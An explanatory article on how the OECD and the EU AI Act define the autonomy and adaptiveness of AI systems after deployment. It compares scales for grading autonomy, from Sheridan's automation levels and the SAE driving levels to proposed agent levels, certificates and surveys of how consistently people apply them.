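# Autonomy and adaptiveness of AI systems after deployment

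## What the OECD definition means by autonomy and adaptiveness

Autonomy and adaptiveness are two properties that governments and standards bodies use to distinguish between artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Autonomy is the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement. For example, an email filter that deletes spam without anyone checking has some autonomy. Adaptiveness is a system's capacity to change its own behaviour through data and interactions, particularly while in use, as when a filter learns from the messages its user moves out of the spam folder. The pairing comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, whose definition of an AI system has included autonomy since 2019 and adaptiveness since November 2023. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses nearly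 the same wording.

Small wording choices in the OECD definition affect many other definitions, and legislators elsewhere tend to carry over any terms it leaves vague. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and collected more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They found that most of the regulatory definitions derive from the OECD's. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, adapted its 2023 definition from the OECD's and from an international standard.

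### Models, systems and what can change

An AI model is the trained or hand-built component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is one or more models together with the software, instructions, tools and interfaces through which people use them. For example, a chatbot is a system that combines a language model with a web page, standing instructions and a search tool. Most current models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in their weights, numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Deployment is the point at which a system enters real use, after its developers have built and tested it.

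A model also depends on its context, which is everything it receives when it produces an output: instructions, the conversation so far, documents that a search tool has fetched, notes from earlier sessions. The newest message or sensor reading is strictly part of the context too, but it helps to write it separately:

y = f(x; w, c)

Here y is the output, x the new input, w the weights and c the rest of the context. The function f is the computation that combines x, w and c, meaning the network's architecture and the software around it. If someone asks a chatbot what to cook tonight, the question is x. If the chatbot has a stored note that this person is vegetarian, the note is part of c, and it changes the answer even though the weights are the same for every user.

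After release, w can change because someone, or the system itself, trains the model further. The context c can change because an operator rewrites the instructions or because the system stores a new note. The world that supplies x can also change while w and c stay the same. When spammers invent new phrasings, the filter responds to each one as it would have at release, but more of its responses are wrong. In the formula, y changes for the same x only if w, c or the software f changes, as f does when a provider ships an update. People can make all of these changes by hand, but adaptiveness concerns the ones that come about through the system's own operation.

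The c in the formula mattered less in early versions of ChatGPT, when it held little beyond the current conversation. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority, traces how OpenAI built up ChatGPT around its language model. The first version, in November 2022, was only a language model. OpenAI added custom instructions in 2023 and began introducing a memory feature in February 2024. Two people can now type the same question into the same model and get different answers because of things they told it months earlier.

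Many language models also generate text partly at random, so the same x, w and c can produce different sentences. For these models, y is best read as the distribution of the system's outputs. This matters for the EU's test of whether a system has adapted.

### How adaptiveness entered the definition

OECD countries began work on a definition of an AI system in 2018 and adopted one in 2019. It defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives set by humans. Its last sentence, "AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy," dealt only with autonomy. The definition did not address what happens to a system's behaviour after release.

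The revision of November 2023 dropped the requirement that humans define the objectives, added "content" to the list of outputs (generative AI had become hard to ignore), and introduced the idea that a system infers how to generate its outputs. The final sentence became:

> Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment.

The new opening makes clear that the sentence compares one system with another. The old phrase, "varying levels", could also be read to mean that a single system's autonomy goes up and down over time. A single system's autonomy can vary, since a coding assistant may ask permission for each command in one setting and run unattended in another. The sentence does not cover this case, so anyone describing such a system has to give its level of autonomy for each way of using it.

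The OECD's *What is AI?*, a post that accompanied its *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system* (2024), most clearly explains why the definition includes adaptiveness. Tests before release provide evidence about the system as it was then. If the system keeps adapting, those assurances may no longer hold, and a regulator would need assurances about every future version under every possible course of future data. The OECD calls this considerably harder than assuring a static system, and suggests building automated testing into the adaptation process as a partial remedy.

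In the new sentence, "after deployment" could apply only to adaptiveness or also to autonomy. The phrase matters much more for adaptiveness, since a system's freedom to act has few consequences before anyone uses it.

### The memorandum's account of the two terms

The OECD defines autonomy as "the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement", once humans have delegated autonomy to it and automated the process. It adds that humans can supervise a system at any stage, including design, data collection, testing, operation and monitoring. It also says that some systems generate outputs without specific instructions from a person.

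The "or" in the OECD's definition joins two different abilities. A system acts without human involvement if no person has to approve its output y before it takes effect, and it learns without human involvement if w and c change with no person involved. A system that retrains itself every night on the day's data, with no engineer looking at the result, is autonomous in the learning sense even if a clerk signs off each of its decisions. It is also adaptive, so autonomy and adaptiveness overlap when a system learns in use without human involvement. Under the OECD's definition, the description "highly autonomous" leaves open whether a system acts alone, learns alone or both.

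*Mind the Gap* (Jego, 2026), a comparison of eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, makes the broader criticism that legal definitions treat autonomy as a single quantity that a system has more or less of. The OECD's wording supports this criticism, since "levels" suggests one scale while "learn or act" describes at least two.

The low end of the scale is also peculiar. Sun and colleagues give the example of a program that computes a credit score, which bank staff then use to approve or refuse a loan. The OECD's 2019 scheme requires a system to have some means of acting on its environment. The program has none of its own, but the scheme allows a human to do the acting, so the staff count as part of an AI system with low autonomy. This convention is workable, but it means that "low autonomy" covers systems that take no action at all.

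The account of adaptiveness has more serious problems. According to the memorandum, the term usually relates to machine-learning systems that can continue to evolve after initial development, and such a system modifies its behaviour through direct interaction with input and data "before or after deployment". The definition includes only "after". If changes before deployment count, then ordinary training counts, since training modifies a system's behaviour through data. Every machine-learning system would then be adaptive, and the term would no longer distinguish a model that its developers froze before deployment from one that continues to learn after it. Only the narrower reading, which takes the definition at face value, preserves that distinction.

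The OECD's texts differ on which part of the system adapts. The memorandum describes a change in the system's behaviour, which on the formula above can come from w or c. The accompanying post refers to systems that "can continue to evolve their models after initial development", which sounds like a change in w. Yet the memorandum also notes that a model's parameters (its weights, in a neural network) change while developers build it, but "usually remain fixed after deployment". Most deployed systems therefore lack adaptiveness if it requires the model to change. Under the memorandum's broader wording, adaptiveness is fairly common, because any system that stores information about its users and later acts on it has changed its behaviour through interaction with data.

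The OECD's examples, a speech recognition system that adapts to an individual's voice and a personalised music recommender, fit either reading. An engineer could build the speech recogniser to retrain some of its weights on the speaker's recordings, or to leave the weights alone and store a short profile of the voice, which the model receives with each new recording. Users would notice no difference. The OECD also mentions that developers can train systems once, periodically or continually. This again suggests w, but it offers little guidance on chatbots with a memory, which were only just appearing when the OECD published the memorandum.

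### The European version

Article 3(1) of the AI Act follows the OECD definition closely but words autonomy and adaptiveness differently. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate ..." and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The EU kept the phrase about autonomy that the OECD had just replaced. It also made clear that "after deployment" belongs to adaptiveness, which is ambiguous in the OECD wording.

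In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained its reading of the article in *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*. The guidelines divide the definition into seven elements and treat autonomy and adaptiveness as distinct but closely related. Autonomy is necessary, so a system with none is not an AI system in law. Adaptiveness is optional because of the word "may", so a system whose behaviour never changes in use can still be an AI system.

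The autonomy condition is easy to meet. A recital of the Act (an introductory passage that helps courts interpret it) requires "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the Commission interprets this as excluding only systems that are operated entirely by hand. A program still qualifies if a person types in every input, as long as it generates the output by itself and no human has specified that output exactly. An example is an expert system that recommends a diagnosis from the symptoms a doctor enters.

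So the condition is almost no guide to how autonomous a given system is. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on the safety of automated driving, objects that the EU text leaves the degree of autonomy or adaptiveness undefined, and that any sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules could count as making decisions. The Commission's guidelines partly meet the second objection by excluding systems that only execute rules people have written. That exclusion rests on the requirement that a system infer, however, so the autonomy condition stays as low as before. The guidelines don't address degree, except to state that the level of autonomy should inform the provider's plans for human oversight and for reducing risk. Leaving degree undefined is defensible in a definition meant to settle which systems the law covers, though it means someone else has to grade how autonomous those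 systems are.

On adaptiveness the Commission gives something closer to a test. It follows the recital in describing adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities" that allow behaviour to change in use, and then adds that an adapted system "may produce different results from the previous system for the same inputs". In the notation above, if w₀ and c₀ are the weights and context at release and w₁ and c₁ those some months later, the system has adapted when there are inputs x for which

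f(x; w₁, c₁) ≠ f(x; w₀, c₀)

An inspector could check whether a system's behaviour has changed by running the same set of inputs at intervals, without knowing how the system works internally. If the model chooses words at random, the inspector would have to run each input many times and compare the spread of answers, because a single different answer could be due to chance. A change in the results would not show that the system had learned anything, since an operator could have rewritten its instructions between tests.

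The result of the test depends on what counts as an input. Suppose a chatbot has stored notes about its user. If "input" means everything that reaches the model, the notes change the input, so the system has not adapted. If it means only what arrives from outside the system, the notes are part of the system and the input is the same, so the system has adapted. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, take the second view and go further. They read "adaptiveness after deployment" as covering accumulated memory, adjustment in response to feedback, and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in the conversation without any change to its weights.

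The Commission's wording supports two readings of adaptiveness. "Self-learning", and the guidelines' reference to discovering patterns beyond those in the original training, suggest changes to the model's weights, w. The comparison of results for the same input suggests that any lasting change in behaviour counts, wherever the system stores it. Since the Act defines AI *systems*, "input" is sensibly read as what enters the whole system. Persistent memory, information that a system stores in one session and reads in later ones, therefore fits well. In-context learning within a single conversation is a weaker candidate, because its effect vanishes when the conversation ends. These questions remain unsettled, since the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

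### Four combinations

Autonomy in action and adaptiveness can occur in any combination. The table gives one system for each.

| | Low adaptiveness | High adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | A scan reader with fixed weights marks possible tumours; a doctor makes every diagnosis. | A dictation program adjusts to its user's voice; the user checks the text before sending it. |
| **High autonomy** | A spam filter with fixed weights deletes mail, and nobody reviews what it deletes. | A customer service agent grants refunds without approval and consults its own notes on past cases. |

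A spam filter can operate autonomously without adapting after deployment. In the Commission's standard example of supervised learning, developers train the filter on emails that people have labelled, and it then classifies new mail using the patterns it learned. It can handle millions of messages without a human decision and without changing, though its results may still get worse because the mail has changed. A dictation program may adapt to one speaker and behave quite differently after a year, yet have little autonomy because the user must press send before its text goes anywhere.

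The table works because it uses only the "act" half of the OECD's definition of autonomy. If "learn" were included, the dictation program would no longer fit its cell, because it adjusts to the voice without human involvement and so has considerable autonomy in learning. Autonomy and adaptiveness could still be treated as independent by asking separately whether a system changes in use and whether a person reviews the changes. For example, a company might let its fraud detector learn from each week's transactions but put the new weights into service only after an analyst approves them, which would make the detector adaptive with little autonomy in learning. It is simpler to use "autonomy" to refer only to action unless learning is the subject.

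### AI agents

The OECD returned to its definition in February 2026 because of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions towards a goal over several steps. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) collects existing definitions of agents and "agentic AI" and maps their features onto the elements of the AI system definition. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account of the paper, reports that all 18 sources reviewed mention objectives and outputs, and most mention autonomy. Adaptiveness and influence on the environment appear often but not in all of them, and only 4 mention data and inputs.

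Writers on agents mostly agree that an agent acts with some independence, but they agree less about whether it must adapt. The OECD summary *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* includes both traits in its description of agents, which perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools as needed, and "adapt to changing inputs and contexts". It uses "agentic AI" only for systems of several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over longer periods with minimal supervision.

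"Adapt" is doing something new in that sentence. A system that gives a different output because it has received a different input has not changed at all; that is what f does in any system, down to a pocket calculator. Agents do go further than this. Nannini and colleagues list feedback-driven adaptation among their characteristics, meaning that the agent looks at the result of an action and revises its plan. If an agent tries to book a flight and the airline's site returns an error, that error joins the context, and the next step takes it into account. The steps run

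y₁ = f(x₁; w, c₁), then y₂ = f(x₂; w, c₂)

where c₂ contains y₁ and what came of it. Within the task, behaviour changes from one step to the next with w fixed. But if the system discards the context when the task is over, tomorrow's agent starts from c₁ again and will meet the same error in the same way. It adapts within tasks without being adaptive in the sense of a deployed system that differs from its earlier self. Once it keeps notes from one task to the next, it is adaptive in that sense too. Someone who reads only that an agent "adapts" will not know which kind it is.

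The OECD paper also separates autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, and the paper distinguishes four levels of it by the human's role in each action. Agency also requires forming goals independently, reasoning over a long horizon and adapting strategy. A thermostat operates by itself but has no agency. Nannini and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They use "full autonomy" to mean complete automation of a task, and set aside as science fiction a system that changes its own goals or intended domain of use without outside control. The distinction is useful because people easily confuse the two, and a system can run for days without human involvement while pursuing a goal that a person wrote at the start.

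In its answer to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the Act has no separate category for agents and needs none, because its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, and it counts as a system because it usually has an interface, which the Act treats as a system component. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

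### Where the model ends and the system begins

That answer depends on distinguishing a model from a system, which Sun and colleagues consider the weakest point in the OECD's texts. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the system's environment, roughly a map that the rest of the system uses, and called the part that turns inputs into outputs the "operational logic". In 2022 it merged the two under the name "AI model". By 2024 the explanatory memorandum used "model" for a core component of a system, a representation, any function from inputs to outputs, a simulation of how the environment will respond, and the rule by which a system picks its actions. The OECD acknowledges that the word has different interpretations. This ambiguity does little harm in a non-binding text. The AI Act, however, gives different duties to the providers of models and of systems, so an unclear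 boundary can leave a duty with the wrong party or with no one.

Sun and colleagues propose their own boundary between model and system for neural networks. The model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. The system consists of one or more models, an interface to the environment, and the configuration that connects them. In a language-model product, they count the weights as part of the model, along with any adapters, which are small sets of extra trained weights that developers attach to specialise it. They count a stored system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), a database from which the system retrieves documents, and an agent's memory store as part of the system. The user's message belongs to neither. This division is nearly the same as the one between w, c and x.

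The OECD remarks that parameters usually stay fixed after deployment. The paper first considers using this as the criterion for what counts as part of a model, then chooses a simpler one, that the part consists of trained parameters. It was right to drop the first criterion, which would have the odd result of excluding weights from the model as soon as they were updated by learning in use.

A criminal case from China shows how much can hang on the parts outside the weights. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that explicit text was an inherent capability of the model and that their app merely exposed it. The court looked instead at what they had built around the model, including altered system prompts and weakened safety constraints,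 and held them responsible for the result. They had changed c and left w alone. (People made these changes deliberately, so the case is not one of adaptiveness, but a system that rewrote its own stored instructions would alter its behaviour by the same route.)

The blurred boundary also makes the OECD's account of adaptiveness, which refers to systems that "evolve their models", hard to interpret. An agent that has spent a year accumulating notes has not adapted if a model is its parameters and architecture, because its weights are unchanged, but it has adapted a good deal if a model is any function from inputs to outputs, because the notes have altered that function. The definition itself avoids this problem because it applies adaptiveness to AI systems and does not mention models. Under that wording the agent is adaptive, but an assessor still has to find out whether the change is in the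 weights, which the model's developer usually controls, or in the instructions and memory, which another company may control.

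## Scales for grading autonomy

Neither the OECD definition nor the AI Act grades autonomy, so anyone who needs a grade has to use a separate scale. Many scales exist, with three to ten levels, and their grades often differ because they measure different things. Some measure who has to approve an action. Others measure how much of a task the machine performs, how many kinds of task it can handle, or whether it can detect when a person should take over.

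### The OECD's four levels

The *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (OECD, 2022) is a set of questions that policymakers can use to describe a system's users, economic setting, data, model and outputs. One question concerns "action autonomy", meaning what has to happen between an output and its effect on the world. The scale for it has four levels, which the OECD credits to work in aviation by Endsley (1987).

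| Action autonomy | Common name | What happens to an output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Human support | The system cannot act on it. A person uses it or ignores it. |
| Low | Human in the loop | The system acts on it if a person agrees. |
| Medium | Human on the loop | The system acts on it unless a person vetoes. |
| High | Human out of the loop | The system acts on it without human involvement. |

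A bank's fraud detector could work at any of these levels. It could show an analyst a list of suspicious accounts, freeze an account once the analyst clicks "agree", freeze it after ten minutes unless the analyst cancels, or freeze it at once. All four versions could use the same model with the same weights, because the difference lies in the surrounding software. Medium autonomy differs from low autonomy in that the account freezes even if the analyst is away.

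The OECD adds that in systems below the top level, the user may also help train the model or validate its outputs. An analyst who clicks "agree" may then both approve the current action and supply data that changes how the detector behaves later.

The OECD's worked examples are harder to follow than its definitions. It grades AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, as high, and a system that helps run a factory as medium. It grades a credit-scoring program and a creative-writing application built on the language model GPT-3 as low. But a program that only gives a bank employee a score cannot act on it, and neither can one that drafts a story for a writer to use or discard. Under the OECD's definitions, both seem to belong under "none". The credit scorer would be low only if the software issued the loan once the employee agreed, and the OECD does not say that it does.

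The OECD's 2024 explanatory memorandum instead orders systems by their type of output. Predictions are the least autonomous, recommendations come next and decisions are the most autonomous. In the memorandum's example, a driver-assistance system might predict that a patch of its camera image is a pedestrian, recommend braking, or decide to apply the brakes.

This ordering works for the car because the name of each output matches what the car does next. It works less well for a spam filter. The filter's model produces a prediction, the probability that a message is spam, but the mail program may delete every message above 95% without anyone checking. The filter therefore ranks at the bottom by type of output but at the top by action autonomy. Action autonomy is the better guide here because it covers the whole system, including the program that deletes the messages.

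### Older scales for machines and cars

Graded scales of automation come from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published that scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The table paraphrases the version that later researchers usually cite and adds the nearest OECD level.

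| Level | What the computer does | Nearest OECD level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | None |
| 2, 3, 4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or only one | None |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Low |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Medium |
| 7, 8, 9 | Acts, then informs the person always, only on request, or only if it decides to | High |
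| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | High |

The OECD's scale roughly matches the middle of this one, but merges the levels at each end. At the lower end, it doesn't distinguish systems by how far they narrow the person's choice. A doctor who sees one suggested drug is in a different position from a doctor who sees twelve, although both are free to prescribe something else. At the upper end, it doesn't distinguish systems by how much people find out afterwards. An agent that deletes files and always reports it is much easier to supervise than one that reports only when asked, but the OECD grades both as high autonomy.

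*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) pointed out that the ten levels mostly describe deciding and acting, although machines also take over the steps before those. It therefore split a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and graded each separately from low to high.

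The model gives each system a profile of four grades instead of a single grade. A program that marks possible tumours on scans has highly automated analysis but leaves the treatment decision to people. An office photocopier that sorts and staples automates action, with almost no analysis. Averaging the four grades could give these two machines similar scores. The model was meant to help engineers choose which functions to automate and how far. They would judge each choice first by its effect on the people involved, then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of errors.

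The best-known scale is J3016, a standard for driving automation from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. It has six levels, starting at level 0, where the driver does everything. At level 1 the system steers or controls speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver keeps watching the road. At level 3 it does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. At level 4 it also handles its own failures under those conditions, for example by stopping safely. At level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could.

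An SAE level depends on how much of the driving the system does, who must step in when something goes wrong, and the conditions in which the system can operate. Levels 3 and 4 differ only in who steps in. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the operating conditions, so a driverless taxi that can work in only one city is at level 4 however well it drives. SAE assigns levels to a driving feature while it is in use, not to the car. It avoids the word "autonomous" on the grounds that these vehicles follow people's instructions and do not govern themselves.

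Writers on AI agents have borrowed freely from the driving levels. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) has six levels for agents that work with databases, and the human becomes a supervisor at level 3. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has only three levels for medical agents. At the lower two, a clinician checks the output before it affects a patient, so neither would rate above "low" on the OECD's scale. The second level ranks above the first because the agent breaks down the task and chooses its own tools. The driving levels are an imperfect model for agents, however. Driving is one task, and engineers can list the roads and weather in which a system works, but no similar list exists for an agent that writes code, answers email and books travel.

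A scale by Mirsky (2025) departs further from the OECD's. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email and a computer's command line, describes the scale's six levels, L0 to L5. An L2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks by itself. An L3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. The agents in the study sent emails, ran commands and managed files on their own, but they appeared to reach only L2 because they could not reliably tell when a situation exceeded their competence.

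Those same actions would get a high grade on the OECD's scale. The two grades are compatible because Mirsky's scale measures whether an agent is fit to work unattended, while the OECD's measures whether it is doing so. An agent that rates high on the OECD's scale and low on Mirsky's is worrying, and identifying one requires both scales.

### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without user involvement. The paper names five levels after the user's role at each. It illustrates them with one imagined agent, whose model, tools and computer stay the same throughout, and one request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

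At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and does most of it while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, they divide the tasks, and the user can take over any step. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out the work but asks for preferences and expertise, and the user can comment or request changes without taking direct control.

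At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent contacts them only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something that requires approval. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off-switch.

Because only the interaction changes in this example, Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every step. A weak one can have a lot, as when an agent that can only use a calculator processes sums in the background all day. (They would say that this agent has high autonomy but low agency, using "agency" for what its tools let it do.)

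The argument is right about restricting agents, which a developer can do at any level of capability. It's less convincing about giving agents more autonomy. A developer can remove every approval step from a weak agent, but the agent will then fail unattended. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy. It seems that capability limits which levels of autonomy are worth using, and people choose among those.

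*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives companies a procedure for grading an agent's capability on five levels and, separately, the autonomy they allow it. The capability grade informs the allowed level but does not determine it. For example, advanced coding agents get a 4 for capability, described as the level of a senior operator, but a company could still require approval for everything they do.

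Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, with an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body would run private tests and then issue the certificate, which other developers and agents could read.

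Autonomy levels can help developers build teams of agents. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer it. The levels can also help in assessing risk. Some AI companies' safety frameworks treat the ability to complete a dangerous task alone as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues note that a level 4 agent that needs one easy approval to do the same task may be about as risky.

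A certificate would cover one set of specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools, in one environment, and the developer would have to renew it when any of these changed. This rule is awkward to apply to adaptive systems. An agent that writes notes for itself changes its own context with each note, and the proposal leaves open whether that counts as a change in specification.

Certification also needs a test, and Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls short of a threshold T, the evaluators repeat the tasks with more and more help from a user. Let u be the amount of help, from 0 for none through 1 for approvals only up to 4 for a user who operates the agent, and let s(u) be the success rate with that much help. The agent's level is then

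L = 5 − u*, where u* is the smallest u for which s(u) ≥ T

Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks alone and on 92% when someone answers its requests for approval. The same agent is at level 5 if the threshold T is 60% and at level 4 if T is 90%. Harder tasks would also lower its grade. The test therefore partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. It also conflicts with their definition of level 5, which requires that users have no way to get involved. An agent that succeeds alone but accepts corrections would pass the test without meeting the definition.

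*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure agents, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

### Autonomy as one dimension of four

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades an agent's autonomy alongside its efficacy (roughly, how much it can affect its environment), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its generality across domains. Together these form an "agentic profile", which the paper gives for AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools and a Waymo self-driving car. A profile can show that a Go program and a driverless car both choose their next move without human approval, but that only the car can physically injure someone.

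The autonomy scale described in *Defining AI Agents* adapts the SAE levels. At level 0 the system depends entirely on whoever directs it. At level 1 it can conduct a single automated task, at level 2 a range of tasks, and at level 5 all tasks without oversight or control. The step from level 1 to level 2 is odd because it depends on the number of tasks a system can do, which sounds like generality, and generality already has its own dimension. On Feng's scale, an agent that learned a second task would stay at the same level unless the user's role changed. Separating the dimensions is a good idea, but the wording of the levels loses some of that separation.

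### One coding agent, several grades

Suppose a developer at a software company gives a coding agent a bug report. The agent reads the company's code, finds the likely cause, edits the files in an isolated copy and runs the tests, all without asking. It then proposes merging the fix into the main version, but the merge happens only if the developer approves it.

| Scale | Writing and testing the fix | Merging the fix |
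|---|---|---|
| OECD | High: nobody approves the edits | Low: the merge needs the developer's agreement |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | All four functions highly automated | Information and analysis high; decision shared, since the agent proposes and the developer approves; action high once approved |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 (approver), for the work as a whole | Level 4 (approver), for the work as a whole |

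The OECD's scale gives the agent two grades and no rule for combining them. An assessor who counts actions would grade it "high", since it may make two hundred edits for every merge. An assessor who looks at the most important action, the merge, would grade it "low". "Low" is the second of four levels on the OECD's scale, while the agent's level 4 on Feng's scale is the fourth of five, so a single approval step puts the agent in the lower half of one scale and near the top of the other. The OECD's "low" reflects how firmly a person controls the merge, while Feng's grade also reflects everything the agent did before it asked for approval.

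Feng's grade is also less certain than it looks. If the agent asked for comments on its plan before starting, it would behave more like a level 3 agent. If the developer could edit the same files halfway through, the agent would have a level 2 feature. The grade from Parasuraman and colleagues is the most informative, but it takes a paragraph to report.

If the company replaces the developer's approval with a ten-minute window to cancel the merge, the OECD's grade for merging rises to medium. Feng's scale has no level that exactly matches this arrangement. The developer is no longer an approver, because the agent doesn't wait for approval, but has more control than an observer, who can only shut the agent down.

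The company could instead keep the approval step and give the agent a password to the live customer database. A bad test run could then erase real records. If the approval rules stay the same, the agent's grade doesn't change on any of the three scales.

### Whether people agree on the grades

A scale is of little use to a regulator if two people who read it give the same system different grades. The OECD tested for such disagreement in June 2021 with an online survey of people from government, business, civil society and universities. It received more than 850 responses, 151 of which fully classified one of seven example systems. Agreement on the level of autonomy, which had three possible answers, averaged 56%. Only agreement on the appropriateness and quality of the data was lower, at 52%. Agreement on risks to human rights, which also had three possible answers, was 70%.

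The 56% agreement may not be far above chance. If the OECD's figure is the average share of people who chose the most popular answer, random guessing would have produced about 45%, because only 7 to 51 people classified each system and chance can give one answer a large share in a small group. AlphaGo Zero was the only system with more than 65% agreement on its autonomy, and it is easy to classify because no human approves its moves. Agreement was 50% or lower for the credit scorer, a shopping recommender and a program that finds icebergs in satellite images.

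The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University ran a more controlled test with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security. In the test, 361 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace for online work, made 1,831 classifications from short descriptions of systems (Aiken, 2021, *Classifying AI Systems*). CSET randomly assigned each person either an early version of the OECD's framework, with nine criteria, or one of three shorter frameworks that covered only autonomy and impact. Aiken called a grade consistent if at least 65% of people chose it, and accurate if at least 65% chose the same grade as a panel of experts.

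People often disagreed when grading autonomy. With the OECD framework, they graded autonomy consistently for only one system out of seven, and that grade differed from the experts'. With the best of the short frameworks, they agreed on the impact of five systems out of eight but on the autonomy of only two. Their inexperience may not fully explain this, since a separate group of 11 US government staff also agreed more often on impact (57% of grades) than on autonomy (29%).

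Interim notes for the OECD (2021), written while CSET was still collecting data, give the opposite impression. They list action autonomy among the criteria that people classified more accurately or consistently. The notes drew on 114 classifications by 38 people and counted a simple majority as success, which was reached for all but two systems. In the final results, only three of the seven systems passed with the OECD version, even when Aiken lowered the threshold for agreement to just over half. The final results deserve more weight because they rest on far more data.

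The OECD's and CSET's figures are not directly comparable. The OECD's respondents were volunteers who each classified one system using a long form. CSET paid its respondents, who filled in two or nine criteria and classified three to five systems each. The two also scored agreement differently. If 60% of people agreed on every system, the OECD would report 60% and CSET would report zero. CSET also compared answers with those of experts, though Aiken considers this the weaker measure because the experts disagreed among themselves and lacked full information. Still, in both tests autonomy was harder to grade than a system's risks or impact.

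Caster, one of the example systems, illustrates a possible reason. It predicts harmful interactions between drugs, and scientists then evaluate its predictions. With the OECD version, 76% of people graded its autonomy as medium, while the experts chose low. Caster does a difficult analysis by itself but takes no action. People may have graded the analysis, while the experts graded the action. Both could be right under the model of Parasuraman and colleagues, in which analysis and action have separate grades.

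Labels that name the function an AI system performs may help people grade its autonomy. The best of CSET's short frameworks used "perception", "decision" and "action" instead of "high", "medium" and "low". Aiken reports that grades were more consistent and accurate with the descriptive labels, but the gain was modest. Individual users were about as accurate with a framework that had equally short definitions and the labels "significant", "some" and "minimal".

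### Whether one number is enough

Critics of single grades have two separate complaints. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego object to any scale because they hold that an agent differs in kind from a chatbot: the surrounding software runs the agent's model in a loop and executes part of its text as commands. In their view, a small, older model in such a loop with permission to change a database has a great deal of agency, while a huge model that only writes text has none.

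That is a good reason not to treat agents as chatbots with less human oversight, but agents can differ in kind from chatbots and still differ in degree from one another. Agents that all run in loops vary in how many steps they take before anyone checks and in which commands need confirmation. Osmond and Jego describe autonomy itself as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's text and the command's execution, which is close to what the OECD's levels record. They also worry that levels turn into legal thresholds. If a rule covers only systems at levels 4 and 5, a level 3 agent that can already plan and act through tools is not covered.

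The other complaint is that a single number doesn't show what the system can reach, what it has permission to do there, or whether anyone can undo the result, which are the things an assessor most needs to know. The coding agent with the database password is an example. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts Feng's levels for regulated industries, treats reversibility as separate from autonomy, because designers decide whether a person must approve an action, while reversibility depends on the action itself. CSET had already asked in its interim notes whether the OECD's framework was missing a question about reversibility, and suggested that policymakers would find one intuitive.

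The advantage of simple levels is that people will use them. The OECD acknowledges a trade-off between an easy assessment and a very accurate one, since accuracy may require details that the average user doesn't have. The interim notes contain some evidence that longer frameworks put people off. People who gave up after reading the nine-criterion version, without finishing any classification, accounted for 48% of all partial responses, compared with 10% for people who gave up after reading the shorter frameworks. However, people who used the short frameworks still disagreed about how to grade autonomy.

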